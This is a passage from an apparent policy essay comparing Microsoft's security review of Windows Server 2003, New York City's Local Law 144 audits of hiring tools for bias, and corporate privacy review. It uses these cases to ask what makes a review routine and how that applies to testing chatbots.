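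The review had at least four of the five signs of a routine, and Lipner and Howard say it significantly affected the default settings of Windows Server 2003. In the two years after the system's release, Microsoft issued one security bulletin for the system's web server, about a flaw in a component that customers had to choose to install. Lipner and Howard, who both worked on the process, called the results encouraging but thought it too early for firm conclusions. Microsoft later published the process for other developers to use, according to its *Trustworthy Computing at 10*.

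Microsoft had two advantages that the delivery company lacks. Attackers and researchers kept finding flaws in its software, and customers had to install a patch for each serious one. A wrong answer about peanuts reaches one customer, who may never report it. Microsoft could also correct its own code, while the delivery company can only build limits around somebody else's model.

Even so, fuzz testing resembles chatbot testing much more than data tracing does. Fuzz tests run for a limited time and aren't guaranteed to find every bug. Lipner and Howard learnt that attacking a finished product is a poor way to make it secure, and that if the final attack finds many bugs, the team should go back and correct the earlier steps. If 12 of the delivery company's 300 allergy tests fail, it should ask whether the model needs to answer allergy questions at all, rather than add 12 sentences to the model's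 instructions.

### A review that stayed mostly on paper

Under New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to choose applicants must publish a yearly audit of each tool for race and gender bias. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators looked for audits at 391 employers and found them at 18.

Nobody can tell how many of the other 373 broke the law, because an employer has to publish an audit only if the tool's output substantially drives its decisions, and the employer judges that for itself. Two companies could use the same software and honestly disagree about whether they have to publish. The law also applies only to employers, although most lease their tools from vendors and can't see the vendor's data or how the software works.

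In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues analysed all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. The law probably doesn't cover some of that software.

Many of the published audits were also weak. An audit compares how often a tool selects each group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8, which just passes a common rule of thumb for detecting discrimination. But if ten more women applied without stating their gender and the tool rejected them all, the real ratio would be about 0.73, which fails. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often change the result from a pass to a fail. The law sets no pass mark, so a failing ratio wouldn't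 have stopped anyone from using the tool.

The audits had standard questions, an independent reviewer and a public record, but nothing triggered them automatically and they could not stop anything. Employers also had a reason not to publish bad results, which could invite a discrimination case much more expensive than the fines of $500 to $1,500 a day for each violation. Enforcement depends on complaints, and *Null Compliance* identified none.

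Local Law 144 resembles a safety rule for deployers more closely than privacy law does. It applies to companies that use other firms' software, and it requires the software's behaviour to be measured as a rate. A similar law for chatbots that also let companies decide whether it covered them would probably produce a few good test reports, while many companies would publish nothing.

### Did privacy get picked because it succeeded?

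Researchers who study only reviews that became routine, such as those at Meta and Microsoft, might conclude that forms and specialists are enough to make a review routine. New York's hiring audits also had forms and specialists, but they did not become routine.

As a case study, privacy shows some failure as well as success. Outside a few closely watched companies, privacy review is still mostly informal, and there is little evidence that reviews protect people. The available evidence on privacy programs is skewed toward the successful ones, though, because Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed leading privacy officers, and companies that abandoned their reviews rarely describe them at conferences.

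Outsiders could discover failures at both Microsoft and Facebook, and those failures became expensive. In New York, an applicant usually couldn't tell whether the law covered the tool that rejected her. This difference probably matters more than the quality of the forms, but three cases can't prove it, especially since they were chosen after their outcomes were known. A fairer test would start with every product review that lawmakers or industry bodies introduced between, say, 2000 and 2010, including reviews for accessibility and children's safety, and count how many software teams still do them.
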